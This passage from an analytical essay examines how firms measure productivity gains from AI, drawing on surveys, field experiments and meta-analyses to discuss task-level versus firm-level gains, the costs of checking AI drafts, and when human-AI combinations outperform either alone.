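The study found that most companies have no systematic way of evaluating AI. Ernst told Chen that companies can measure individual tasks quite precisely, by counting the calls staff answer or the CVs a human resources department processes. But most have no rigorous measure for a whole employee, a team or the company.

A job contains many tasks, so saving time on one of them doesn't necessarily increase a worker's output. Merola and colleagues cite a representative survey of 5,512 Korean workers, in which those who used generative AI at work saved an average of 3.8 percent of their active working time. The time they saved was only weakly related to changes in their output. Some of it went into leisure at work and some into other tasks. An employer who multiplied the minutes saved by the hourly wage would be counting a benefit that the company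 may never have received.

Productivity is also harder to measure in teams, because one person's faster work can create more work for colleagues. The same review cites research on software developers whose increased code contributions led to longer team discussions. A count of code written would include the extra code but not the extra time colleagues spent on discussion. Many teams also produce things that are hard to count, such as legal advice or a training programme.

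Ernst said some companies were hesitating to invest in AI because they could not measure the return. He argued that a chief financial officer who spends millions or even billions on AI tools without knowing the return has little reason to spend more. This is plausible, though 51job's survey suggests that many companies invest anyway. Nearly 30 percent could not yet judge what AI had done for them, but more than half planned to increase their spending. They may be more concerned about falling behind competitors than about measuring the return.

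Other surveys also suggest that measurement lags behind use. In the employment relations study by Zhaopin and Peking University, 59.7 percent of enterprises had used digital employees to some degree, Xinhua reported. The 13.4 percent that treated them as formal staff, with performance indicators, were a little over a fifth of those users. Some of the others may evaluate their systems less formally. An indicator for a digital employee, such as the number of requests it completes, still measures a task, so it doesn't solve the problem that Ernst describes.

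KPMG's global technology report for 2026 found that 88 percent of organisations surveyed were building AI agents into their systems, but only 24 percent reported a return on investment across multiple uses of AI, according to Xinhua. The second figure is a fairly demanding measure, since it excludes a company with only one very profitable use. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the China Center for Information Industry Development, blamed the technology more than how companies accounted for returns. He told Xinhua that agents were not yet reliable enough for long tasks, which kept companies from using them in their core operations. Both explanations could be true of the same company, and without better records its managers would struggle to tell a disappointing system from a useful one that nobody has evaluated.

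### Kuwait and Vietnam

The ILO found similar weaknesses in Kuwait. Merola and colleagues cite its 2026 study of AI adoption in the country's private sector as evidence of poor measurement and missing performance indicators, especially in small and medium-sized firms. A firm that kept no records from before it adopted AI would struggle to prove even a large gain. The press accounts of the Chinese study do not mention whether the researchers checked the companies' figures against records.

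The ILO's *When AI meets decent work* describes a better measured pilot at a Vietnamese factory, in which Hanoi Industry Trading Investment (HITI) introduced a camera system that uses AI to inspect mechanical mesh components. RIDE, a Vietnamese research institute, had assessed the work on site and mapped its steps. Inspection time fell from 20 seconds to 5, and defect detection accuracy rose from 95 percent with people alone to 99 percent with people and AI together. The factory also reduced its quality control team from ten workers to three senior supervisors and retrained the other seven for different roles.

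These numbers are unusually consistent. If inspecting a part takes a quarter of the time, the same volume needs a quarter of the labour, or 2.5 people instead of 10, and HITI kept three. If the team still inspects as many parts as before, each member handles 3.3 times as many. The error rate fell from 5 percent to 1 percent over the same period, so inspections became more accurate as well as faster. The insurer's figures in the Chinese study would be much more convincing with a similar measure of quality, such as the share of customers whose problem the first reply solved.

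"Accuracy" needs a definition. If it means the share of all parts that the inspection classifies correctly, it can be high while many defects get through. Suppose 20 of 1,000 parts are defective and the inspection is 99 percent accurate, so it makes ten mistakes. If all ten are defective parts passed as good, the factory has missed half of its defects. It has caught every defect if the ten are instead good parts that were rejected, though some of those may be wasted. A manufacturer would therefore want to know both how often the inspection passes defective parts and how often it rejects good ones.

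HITI is also a favourable example, because it was one of five companies selected for AI pilots under an ILO programme and the ILO singles it out for its strategic approach. The published account doesn't include the cost of the system, the length of the trial or the results at a comparable factory without AI. It shows a large gain in inspection, but the factory still employs the seven people who left the inspection team. HITI's overall productivity gain depends on what they produce in their new jobs.

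## From faster tasks to a more productive firm and economy

HITI's inspectors check parts four times as fast as before, but inspection is only one of the jobs in a factory. How much a faster task raises a firm's productivity depends mostly on the share of the firm's working time that the task takes up.

### Why a large gain can shrink

Suppose that a task takes up a share *s* of working time and AI makes it *g* times faster. Work that used to take one hour now takes 1 − *s* hours for everything else and *s*/*g* hours for the task. Output per hour therefore rises by the factor

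1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*g*).

The insurer's customer service staff in the ILO study handled 2.5 times as many items a day as before. If customer service took up 10 percent of the company's working time (an assumed figure), the same work would now take 0.9 + 0.1/2.5 = 0.94 of the original time, and the whole company would produce 1/0.94 ≈ 1.064 times as much per hour, a gain of 6.4 percent. Even if AI did the task instantly, the gain could not exceed about 11 percent, because the other 90 percent of the work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component can speed up a program.

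| Share of working time | Task 2.5 times faster | Task 10 times faster | Task instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.4% | +9.9% | +11.1% |
| 30% | +22.0% | +37.0% | +42.9% |
| 60% | +56.3% | +117.4% | +150% |

A firm that uses AI for a tenth of its work would benefit more from using it on other tasks too than from waiting for a faster system. Tripling that share at the same speed adds more than 15 percentage points to the firm's productivity gain, while making the original tasks instant adds less than 5.

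The formula assumes that employees spend all the time they save on equally productive work. In the insurer example, AI frees 6 percent of working hours. If the company turns half of that time into extra output, the gain is 3.2 percent. If the customer service staff just have quieter days, the gain is zero. The company could also produce the same output with 6 percent fewer paid hours, which would raise output per hour by the full 6.4 percent. Judging by the Korean survey of workers who used generative AI, it is probably common for only part of the saved time to be reused.

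A bottleneck at another step can also cancel the gain from speeding up a task. Suppose an insurer has enough staff to register 500 claims a day, assess 200 and pay 400. It completes 200 a day. If AI makes registration 2.5 times faster, the insurer can register 1,250 claims a day but still completes 200, and its registration clerks may need months of training before they can help with assessment. If AI makes assessment 2.5 times faster instead, the insurer can assess 500 claims a day, and the number it completes doubles to 400, the most it can pay.

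### Experiments at an online retailer

The best causal evidence on where AI raises productivity within a single company comes from a large cross-border shopping platform whose own products come mainly from Chinese vendors. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied seven experiments that the platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. In six, the platform randomly assigned consumers to either a version with generative AI or its usual service. In the seventh, it randomised products instead. The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the experiments.

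| Use of AI | What consumers got without it | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Descriptions by people, or none | +2.1% |
| Marketing messages on phones | Standard messages by staff | +1.6%, not statistically significant |
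| Titles of Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −4.5%, not statistically significant |

The chatbot did so well largely because shoppers with a question before a purchase had been getting no answer. The platform kept its few human agents for problems after a purchase. In a further comparison, the chatbot's service was only about as good as that of human agents. The 16.3 percent therefore mostly measures the value of answering customers at all. It is also a rough estimate, since its standard error implies a 95 percent range of about 5 to 28 percent.

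Payment disputes were similarly short-staffed. Sellers left more than half of them unanswered, and three to five outsourced workers could handle only a small fraction of the rest carefully. AI agents raised the success rate in these disputes by 15 percent, according to the platform's own data team. The advertising titles had no such staff shortage. Fang and colleagues suggest that the AI, which nobody had adapted to advertising, left out words that shoppers commonly search for.

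The four uses with positive estimates added roughly $5 a year in sales per consumer. Prices and other inputs stayed the same, so the platform sold more with the same resources, apart from the cost of the AI. Return rates and customer ratings did not get worse, which makes it less likely that the AI led people to make purchases they regretted.

The national gain could still be much smaller than the platform's. Some of the extra customers would presumably have bought a similar product elsewhere, and Fang and colleagues note that competition could offset the gains once rivals adopt AI too. The platform's managers also chose the uses they considered most promising, so the average use might bring smaller gains. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two consulted for it. But the experiments used AI from 2023 and 2024, and today's systems are far more capable.

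### Studies of whole firms

Researchers can rarely assign AI to entire companies at random. Instead, they can look for an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but doesn't affect its productivity in any other way.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses this method on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States. It matches European firms with similar American ones and uses the American firms' adoption rates to predict adoption in Europe. A talented new manager in Milan might both buy AI and raise productivity in other ways, but would not affect adoption in Ohio. With such influences removed, the paper finds that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average. By the formula above, a firm would gain about that much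 if AI made 6.4 percent of its work 2.5 times faster.

The method could still give a wrong result if something else, such as rising demand for an industry's products, increased both adoption in America and productivity in Europe. The researchers attribute the gain to capital deepening (more capital per worker) and find no fall in employment. Total factor productivity therefore probably rose by less than 4 percent.

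Medium and large firms made most of the gains. According to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, 45 percent of large firms had deployed AI, compared with 24 percent of small ones. An extra percentage point of spending on training increased AI's effect by 5.9 percent. Taken literally, that would raise a 4 percent gain only to about 4.2 percent. Slashdot calls the difference enormous, so the figure may be in percentage points.

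The study of S&P 500 companies by Yu and colleagues found no consistent link between deeper AI adoption and revenue per employee. But outside the technology sector, firms' profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower when they were piloting AI than when they had not adopted it, and 12.6 points higher when they had integrated it deeply. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. It occurs because firms pay for data, software and reorganisation before they get the benefits.

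The evidence for the high end of the curve is weak because only 19 non-technology firms had reached deep integration. Yu and colleagues treat all their results as correlations. The lack of a link with revenue per employee doesn't prove that productivity stayed the same. A firm that uses AI to spend less on suppliers keeps more of each sale without selling more, and price cuts like the education company's can lower revenue per employee.

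In *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) followed more than 3,000 listed Chinese firms from 2016 to 2022. They scored each firm's AI capability by its job advertisements, its AI-related assets and how often its annual report mentioned AI. They used patents to measure how ready the firm's technical fields were for AI. If many patents in a field also carry an AI classification, engineers have presumably found ways to combine AI with that field. In drug discovery, one of their examples, early AI projects struggled because biomedical data were fragmented or inaccessible, and later ones did better after large databases became available.

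In their model, the effect of extra AI capability on the next year's productivity is

*a* + *b* × *R*,

where *R* is readiness on a scale from 0 to 1. They found a negative *a* and a positive *b*, so AI investment lowers productivity in fields with low readiness and starts to pay only when *R* exceeds −*a*/*b*. The benefit came from progress in the field as a whole. Firms that moved their own patenting towards fields with more AI gained nothing measurable from doing so.

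In the basic estimates, firms with the highest readiness have labour productivity only 3 percent of a standard deviation higher than firms with the lowest readiness and equal AI capability. When Zeng and colleagues used the number of AI policies in a firm's province as an instrumental variable, the estimates were 10 to 20 times as large. They conclude that the true effect is larger than the basic estimates. Provinces with many AI policies may also help their companies in other ways, which could explain the increase instead. However, the policies did not predict productivity at firms without AI investments, which is evidence against this explanation.

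Zeng and colleagues advise firms to wait until AI suits their field. That advice may be out of date, because their data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Generative AI can work with ordinary documents and needs less specialised data than the systems they studied. Their broader finding, that a company's return on AI depends partly on work done outside the company, could well hold for generative AI too.

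### Returns and national statistics

A productivity gain doesn't guarantee a profit. Suppose a company with a wage bill of 100 million yuan saves 6 percent of its paid hours, worth 6 million a year. If its AI costs 4 million a year to run, the company earns a 50 percent return on that spending. If the AI costs 7 million, the company loses money even though its labour productivity has risen by 6.4 percent. This may partly explain why only 24 percent of the organisations in KPMG's survey reported returns across several uses of AI. Researcher Zhong Xinlong told Xinhua that security was also holding back large-scale use, because agents could leak data or carry out unauthorised operations.

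The effects of AI also tend to be smaller in the economy than in the laboratory. In the studies reviewed in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), gains were roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. They were generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not arrange. In Denmark, the economic effects were below 1 percent.

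These findings can all be true, because more than 70 percent of the experiments covered simple, well-defined tasks, which may take up only a small part of a job. The review also found that many traditional companies changed little about how they were organised even when individual employees became more productive, so saved time could easily go to waste. However, the review dates from September 2025, and its studies mostly tested AI well behind the best now available.

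More recent accounts also describe limited effects. Castellacci concludes from the firm-level literature that productivity effects are positive on average but still small. In a May 2026 note, the École normale supérieure in Paris (ENS, 2026) cites an estimate by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that US labour productivity ran only about 1.9 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

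The excess over the old productivity trend seems too large to dismiss. It amounts to about 0.7 points a year, well within the OECD's forecast of 0.4 to 0.9 points from AI. But the figure doesn't show that AI caused the excess, because a comparison with an old trend can't separate the causes. Productivity may have grown faster because of changes that began during the pandemic, for example.

### Do large gains need new business models?

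Ernst says the effects are modest because most companies have changed too little. He told Chen that changing tasks and workflows is important but not enough to raise productivity across an economy. He reasons that past technologies brought their real gains when companies changed their business models, and that AI will follow the same pattern.

History supports the first premise only in part. When factories first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. Productivity rose much faster in the 1920s, after factories had given machines their own motors and arranged them in the order of the work. Most of those factories still made and sold goods in much the same way, so on the ILO's scale they had redesigned a workflow. The research on computers that Yu and colleagues cite similarly found higher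 returns when firms also changed their organisation and skills. The internet supports Ernst's argument better, since much of its effect on shopping came through companies that sold things in a new way.

Decent evidence supports the second premise. The J-curve in profit margins is what one would expect if AI, like earlier technologies, required costly reorganisation first. Zeng and colleagues also cite a study of US census data which found that productivity fell by 2 percent after firms adopted AI. In December 2026, Xinhua reported that Chinese businesses were beginning to change management structures and job responsibilities as agents moved from trials into practical use.

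But AI could raise productivity faster than the electric motor did. Employees can give it instructions in ordinary language, so a firm can start without much new equipment or any programmers. A firm that rents AI can also switch to a more capable model within months, whereas a motor stays the same once installed. Both *s* and *g* in the formula can rise even if the firm's managers do nothing.

Even if both premises are true, Ernst's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because business-model changes may have produced the largest gains in the past without being the only source of gains. Many small improvements can also add up. If every firm in a country achieved the 6.4 percent gain from the insurer example over ten years, without changing what it sells, national labour productivity would grow about 0.6 percentage points faster each year, which is again within the OECD's range. If only firms with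 40 percent of the country's output did so, the increase would be about 0.25 points a year. Either amount would matter to the country's living standards.

Castellacci describes how KPMG used AI to speed up its consulting work without changing its business model or the service it sold. KPMG took an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone and gave it 200,000 pages of KPMG records on moving clients between software systems. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. If they worked eight hours a day and reused all of that time, their output per hour would rise by 23 percent. Castellacci cites research that such new uses of existing technology are rare but especially valuable, so most firms should not expect gains this large.

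The adding-up argument also has a limit, because each firm can make a given improvement only once. Growth would slow again unless AI kept taking on further tasks. A weaker version of Ernst's claim therefore seems right: task and workflow gains can lift national productivity for some years, but the largest and longest-lasting gains probably require deeper changes in what companies do.

Some of those changes may come from new companies. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, examined more than 12 million firms registered in China from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into cells of about 5 square kilometres and compared cells that had produced AI patents in the 2010s with others in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms per cell each quarter than the others. These extra firms totalled 51,000 a quarter, about 6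 percent of all new firms in China.

Small firms accounted for the entire increase, and the number of new large firms fell. Many of the new businesses were in retail, business services and online platforms, like Zhang Qianchao's cap shop. The cells had not been diverging before the release, and places with many patents outside AI showed no comparable surge, so generative AI is a plausible cause. But registration data don't measure how productive the new firms are or how long they will last. A new shop adds little to national output if it mainly takes customers from an older one.

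### A timetable built from tasks

The 2025 brief on China's economy that Ernst contributed to projected large national gains without any change in business models. Peng and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research institute of the investment bank China International Capital Corporation (CICC), modelled when AI would become cheaper than labour.

The researchers first divided all work into 16 basic tasks, including lifting things, processing text, managing people and caring for others. CICC analysts covering 19 industries then estimated how each industry divides its working hours among these tasks. The researchers projected the cost of having AI or a robot do an hour's worth of each task in every year to 2050. They included the costs of equipment, maintenance and training, and allowed for a delay of about two to four years between a successful invention and its full use.

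In the model, AI does all of a task in an industry once it costs less per hour than labour there. Industries with higher wages therefore switch earlier, and the changes are abrupt. In transport and logistics, workers spend 61.8 percent of their time on moving around and finding routes, mostly by driving. AI's share of working time in that industry jumps from 23.1 percent in 2046 to 84.9 percent in 2047, the year the machines become cheaper than labour for this task.

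To turn these shares into output, the model treats the tasks as complements, so slow tasks limit the gains from faster ones. It gives somewhat larger gains than the formula at the start of this section, because it lets firms do a little more of the tasks that become faster. With the model's elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the insurer's gain would be 7.8 percent instead of 6.4.

Peng and colleagues projected that AI would add about 7.1 trillion yuan to China's GDP by 2030, 21.8 trillion by 2035 and 127.4 trillion by 2050. For comparison, China's GDP in 2024 was about 135 trillion yuan. The projected gains start slowly because, under the cost rule, few tasks are cheap enough to do with AI in the first years.

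Parts of the timetable already look wrong. In finance, AI's share of working time for 2026 is 5.5 percent, which equals the time spent on physical strength (1.7 percent) and numbers (3.8 percent) combined. The figures for later years imply that AI takes over text processing in finance only around 2035, though the brief's summary lists text among the first tasks that AI will take over. Chatbots already process text in offices across China at very low cost. In the model, machines do all the mining work that requires strength, 22 percent of working time, by 2025.

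The cost forecasts came from sources published in 2024 or earlier, and the division of working hours depends on analysts' judgement. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that their projections could be too high or too low, and planned surveys and interviews to improve the data. The model also keeps each industry's mix of tasks fixed, so it leaves out the new products and business models that Ernst now considers most important. Errors in the timing of office work and physical work might partly cancel out in the national total, but they would matter more to a government using the timetable to decide which industries to prepare first. It might start with miners when office workers needed help sooner.

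## Hybrid workflows and what people contribute to them

Companies rarely switch an entire task to AI at once, although the timetable by Peng and colleagues assumes they do so as soon as AI costs less than labour. ZTE, Mengniu and HITI all use hybrid workflows, in which people still do, direct or check some of the steps. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026), a paper on how to design such combinations of people and AI, traces the idea to Joseph Licklider, who in 1960 imagined a "man-computer symbiosis" in which computers would extend human thinking.

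The ILO's reported finding about such workflows leaves open whether people cause part of the gain. The answer depends on which steps they keep.

### How people and AI divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, AI writes a draft and a person checks it. In customer service, for example, the AI suggests a reply to a message, and an employee sends it, edits it or writes a different one. The employee still sees every case, so the time saved depends on how quickly they can judge a draft.

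AI can also handle routine cases and pass the rest to people. On a production line, a camera system might accept parts that are clearly good, reject those that are clearly faulty and send an inspector only the few it can't classify with confidence. This saves more time, but nobody catches the mistake when the system treats a difficult case as routine. The *AI Native Index Report 2026*, a Chinese survey report, found that 62 percent of firms had given routine tasks to AI in at least some departments, according to Chen Hanyang (陈涵旸, 2026) of the *Economic Information Daily*.

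In another hybrid workflow, a person plans and AI executes. A recruiter might set the requirements for a job, and an agent then searches for candidates, writes to them and books interviews. The recruiter decides what counts as a good result but doesn't see every step. Lin Fan, the founder of the Chinese professional network Maimai, judges people's skill at this by whether they can get an agent to work alone for more than an hour. He thinks this requires defining the goal, setting limits and having the AI verify its own work. Zhao Wenqi (赵雯琪, 2026) reported in *National Business Daily* that 27 percent of respondents to an August 2026 Maimai survey had run an agent for at least an hour. Among those who had done so with a coding agent, 63.3 percent said AI now did more than half of their work. Maimai's users are probably more technical than most Chinese workers, so the national shares are likely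 lower.

Companies seem to be giving AI longer assignments. Chen Hanyang writes that 30 percent of respondents to BCG's 2026 global survey said their organisation had integrated agents into its workflows, up from 13 percent a year earlier. In a *Securities Times* article on workplace surveys by Zhaopin, Guo Bohao (郭博昊, 2026) writes that employees used to call up AI tools one at a time but now delegate a series of linked tasks and review the work at key points.

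Under full automation, people build and maintain the system but do not work on individual cases. Some workflows that look hybrid are in fact fully automated, because the person at the end approves everything. Kang Yan, the chief executive of Zhaopin, warned that people face endless approvals if AI asks for permission at every step, and that they no longer exercise independent judgement if AI writes both the material and the conclusions and they only sign. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) discusses the same problem in research. It recommends deciding in advance when to accept an AI recommendation automatically and when a person must review it, to avoid keeping a human only "ceremonially" in the loop.

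A company can't tell from a reviewer's signature whether the reviewer actually checked the draft. The rejection rate doesn't show this either, since a reviewer who rejects one draft in twenty at random will also have a rejection rate of 5 percent. The company could test the review by adding 50 drafts with known errors to the normal flow without telling the reviewer. If the reviewer stops 45 of them, the check is real, but if the reviewer stops only three, the company is paying for a reviewer in a process that is close to fully automated.

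### What checking costs

Suppose an office has 100 cases, and each takes an employee 10 minutes without AI. When AI drafts the cases, the employee checks every draft and redoes the faulty ones from scratch.

| | Checking | Redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | None | 1,000 minutes |
| Good drafts | 100 × 2 minutes | 15 × 10 minutes | 350 minutes |
| Poor drafts | 100 × 6 minutes | 40 × 10 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

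With good drafts, the office completes almost three times as many cases per hour. With poor drafts it gains nothing, even though AI wrote all 100 drafts and the employee kept 60 of them. More generally, if a case takes *t* minutes by hand, a check takes *c* minutes and a share *r* of drafts needs redoing, AI saves time only when

*c*/*t* + *r* < 1.

This sum is 0.35 for the good drafts and exactly 1 for the poor ones. A company that counts only how many drafts its staff accept would miss the time spent checking them. The condition is hardest to meet for long reports that cite many documents, because they can take nearly as long to check as to write.

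The office could also send out the good drafts unread. That takes almost no time, but 15 faulty cases reach customers. If each costs *h* minutes to put right later, skipping the check costs 15*h* minutes, compared with 350 for checking and redoing. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if a missed fault costs more than about 23 minutes. In general, the threshold is

*h* > *t* + *c*/*r*.

This assumes that the reviewer spots every fault. If they spot only half, the office spends the same time checking but prevents half as much damage, so the threshold rises to about 37 minutes and a careless check can be worse than none.

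### Why reported gains don't prove that people matter

The claim that gains come mainly through hybrid workflows can simply mean that most firms that use AI also keep people in the workflow, and that those firms report gains. Both are plausible, but they don't show that the people cause some of the gain, as the claim is often taken to mean. If nearly every firm keeps people in the process, nearly every gain will occur in a hybrid workflow, including gains at firms where the people add nothing or make the results worse.

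To test the stronger claim, a company would assign similar cases at random to people alone, AI alone, and people and AI together. Comparing the joint result with the result for people alone would show what AI adds, and comparing it with the result for AI alone would show what people add. A fourth group, in which a person approves the AI's work without checking it, would show whether any benefit comes from the checking. The company would need to measure errors as well as speed, since a person who slows the work may still prevent an expensive mistake.

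At the Vietnamese factory HITI, people and AI together were more accurate (99 percent) than people alone (95 percent), but the published account has no figure for the camera system alone. The three remaining supervisors add two points if the system alone would have reached 97 percent, but subtract half a point if it would have reached 99.5. There is also no AI-only figure to compare with the Chinese insurer's jump in the number of items handled, and Chen Xiyu doesn't report how its staff and the AI share the work.

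*Generative AI at Work* (2025), a well-known field study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, leaves the question open. The study followed 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, which agents could use, change or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, with larger gains for less experienced staff.

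This is strong evidence that AI helped the agents, but it doesn't measure what the agents added, because no customers dealt with the AI alone. The assistant used GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that would probably have handled many complaints badly by itself, so people were presumably essential then. Agents also contributed less visibly, because the assistant had learned from past chats, including those of the company's best agents.

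### Experiments with people, AI and both

Some experiments do include all three groups. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes one that used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

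If a travel website that relied on people to find fake reviews switched to a hybrid workflow, its accuracy would rise from 55 to 69 percent. The website could sincerely credit the hybrid workflow for the gain, but AI alone would have been even more accurate. In the bird example, people and AI each corrected some of the other's mistakes, so the combination was more accurate than either alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. A rough calculation for hotel reviews fits this explanation. Each review is either genuine or fake, so when the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 48 percent of the reviews, and the AI would be right in roughly seven out of ten of those. An overall accuracy of 69 percent would then mean that people chose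 correctly in only about six out of ten disagreements. They would have been more accurate by always deferring to the AI.

To combine the results of many such experiments, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. With a small correction for sample size, this gives Hedges' *g*. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average is half a standard deviation better than the other's.

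Across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). They call an improvement over people alone "human augmentation" and use "synergy" only when the combination beats both people and AI. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.74) but worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

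This affects how to interpret the ILO's finding, because companies usually compare a new workflow with their own past, when people worked without AI. In these experiments, that comparison showed a large gain precisely where the human contribution made the result worse. A survey of firms could therefore show large gains from hybrid workflows even if many of the firms would do better with less human involvement.

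Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative, and about 85 percent of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Creative tasks looked more promising, with a *g* of 0.19 compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, but this was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues hoped that generative AI would do better because people could supply the idea while AI filled in the routine parts.

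Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of people without it. But in the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse on average than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

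The project is itself an example of people planning and AI executing. The researchers wrote the rules for including studies, and AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers then checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, as did an agent from a different model family. That agent agreed with 83 percent of the decisions on whether to include a paper and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked. The checks were small, so some errors probably remain, but they would have to be numerous and mostly in one direction to reverse the result.

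In the 2024 data, combining people with AI had a clear benefit when the people were better than the AI. That benefit seems to have shrunk, because in the 2026 data combinations did not beat the stronger partner, people alone, by a wide margin in such cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relies on the 2024 data when it argues that adding a person helps if the person is the stronger partner and destroys value if the AI is. The claim about stronger AI still has support, but the claim about stronger people now has less.

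How the partners divide the work also seems to matter. In more than 95 percent of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as when AI drafts and a person checks. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each side in advance. The 2026 analysis had more evidence on this, and combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, whether measured against people alone or against the better performer. That favours workflows in which AI takes the routine cases, or each side does the steps it is good at, over those in which a person reviews everything. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

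The 2026 analysis doesn't separate its results by how capable the AI was. It also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the systems are well behind today's. In a 2024 trial it cites, by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for doctors who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could use GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, presumably because they used it like a search engine or trusted their own first view. As models improve, the gap between AI alone and people using it will widen unless people learn when to defer.

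The experiments may still understate what people contribute at work. Researchers can test AI alone only on tasks it can complete alone, which leaves out jobs where someone has to visit a customer or find out what a manager really wants. The studies also tend to score one case at a time. At the mould factory in Qingdao, the most valuable human work was probably standardising the drawings and finding out why a part came out too large, and an experiment that scored individual sets of machine instructions would measure neither.

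Experimenters also err in the other direction. They count submitting AI output unchanged, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call "passive pasting", as working with AI, although it is closer to automation.

### Digital employees and unclear rules

The best recent figures on how Chinese firms and workers arrange hybrid workflows come from Zhaopin and Peking University's survey of employment relations. Press accounts disagree on what its headline figures measure. Xinhua reported in English that 59.7 percent of enterprises use digital employees and 13.4 percent of enterprises count them as formal staff. Guo Bohao writes instead that 59.7 percent of *professionals* work at enterprises that use them. If Guo is right, the survey gives more weight to large employers, and the share of enterprises using digital employees could be much lower. The Chinese wording could also mean that the 13.4 percent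 is a share of only those with digital employees, in which case about 8 percent of the whole sample counted them as formal staff.

Including software in the headcount suggests that management has given it a defined job and expects results from it, but doesn't show how much work people still do. A digital employee might answer every routine question without help, or it might write drafts that a colleague rewrites.

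In the survey, 60.9 percent of professionals preferred an arrangement in which people lead decisions and processes while AI assists. These are workers' views, and employers may prefer something else. Guo also reports that respondents most often wanted people to make the final decisions on customers' rights, safety and major business risks (60.1 percent), followed by employees' rights and pay (53 percent) and personnel decisions such as hiring and dismissal (49.9 percent).

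These choices fit the formula for checking quite well. A wrongful dismissal or a safety failure is expensive to put right, so a human check can be worthwhile even if the AI is rarely wrong. But the formula justifies a check only if it finds errors. When the AI is more accurate than a person, letting the person make the final decision could add errors, as happened with the hotel reviews. An employee facing dismissal may still value a person's involvement, because they can argue with a manager and expect an explanation.

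Company rules lag behind these preferences. In the survey, 51.3 percent of companies had vague rules or none on who owns the intellectual property in AI output, and 24 percent had a clear rule that the company and its employees share it. The remaining quarter or so presumably assign it to either the company or the employee. Ownership affects how much people are willing to contribute to a hybrid workflow. Kang said performance reviews need to recognise experienced staff who turn years of know-how into methods that colleagues and even AI can reuse, or nobody will want to share their best skills. Mengniu's cattle diagnosis tool depended on one employee's willingness to share such know-how.

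Reviewers who are judged by how many cases they close have a reason to sign without reading, and they may still be blamed for errors. In the survey, 42.2 percent of respondents thought that appraisals should cover finding problems, verifying results and taking responsibility. A company that adopted this would also need to give reviewers enough time to check cases and the authority to stop them.

### Will the human share last?

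People will probably review a shrinking share of routine cases as AI improves. When 15 of 100 drafts are faulty, checking all of them saves time if a missed fault takes more than 23 minutes to fix. If only one in 100 is faulty, that threshold rises to 210 minutes. For most customer questions, the office would then do better to check a small sample, or only the cases where a mistake would be serious.

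People's own corrections can speed this up. Engineers in Qingdao, for example, added an automatic check, so nobody should have to catch that error again. Maimai's figures on hour-long agent runs suggest the same trend, and Lin Fan expects agents to start looking for work themselves instead of waiting for assignments. If he is right, agents would do even some of the planning.

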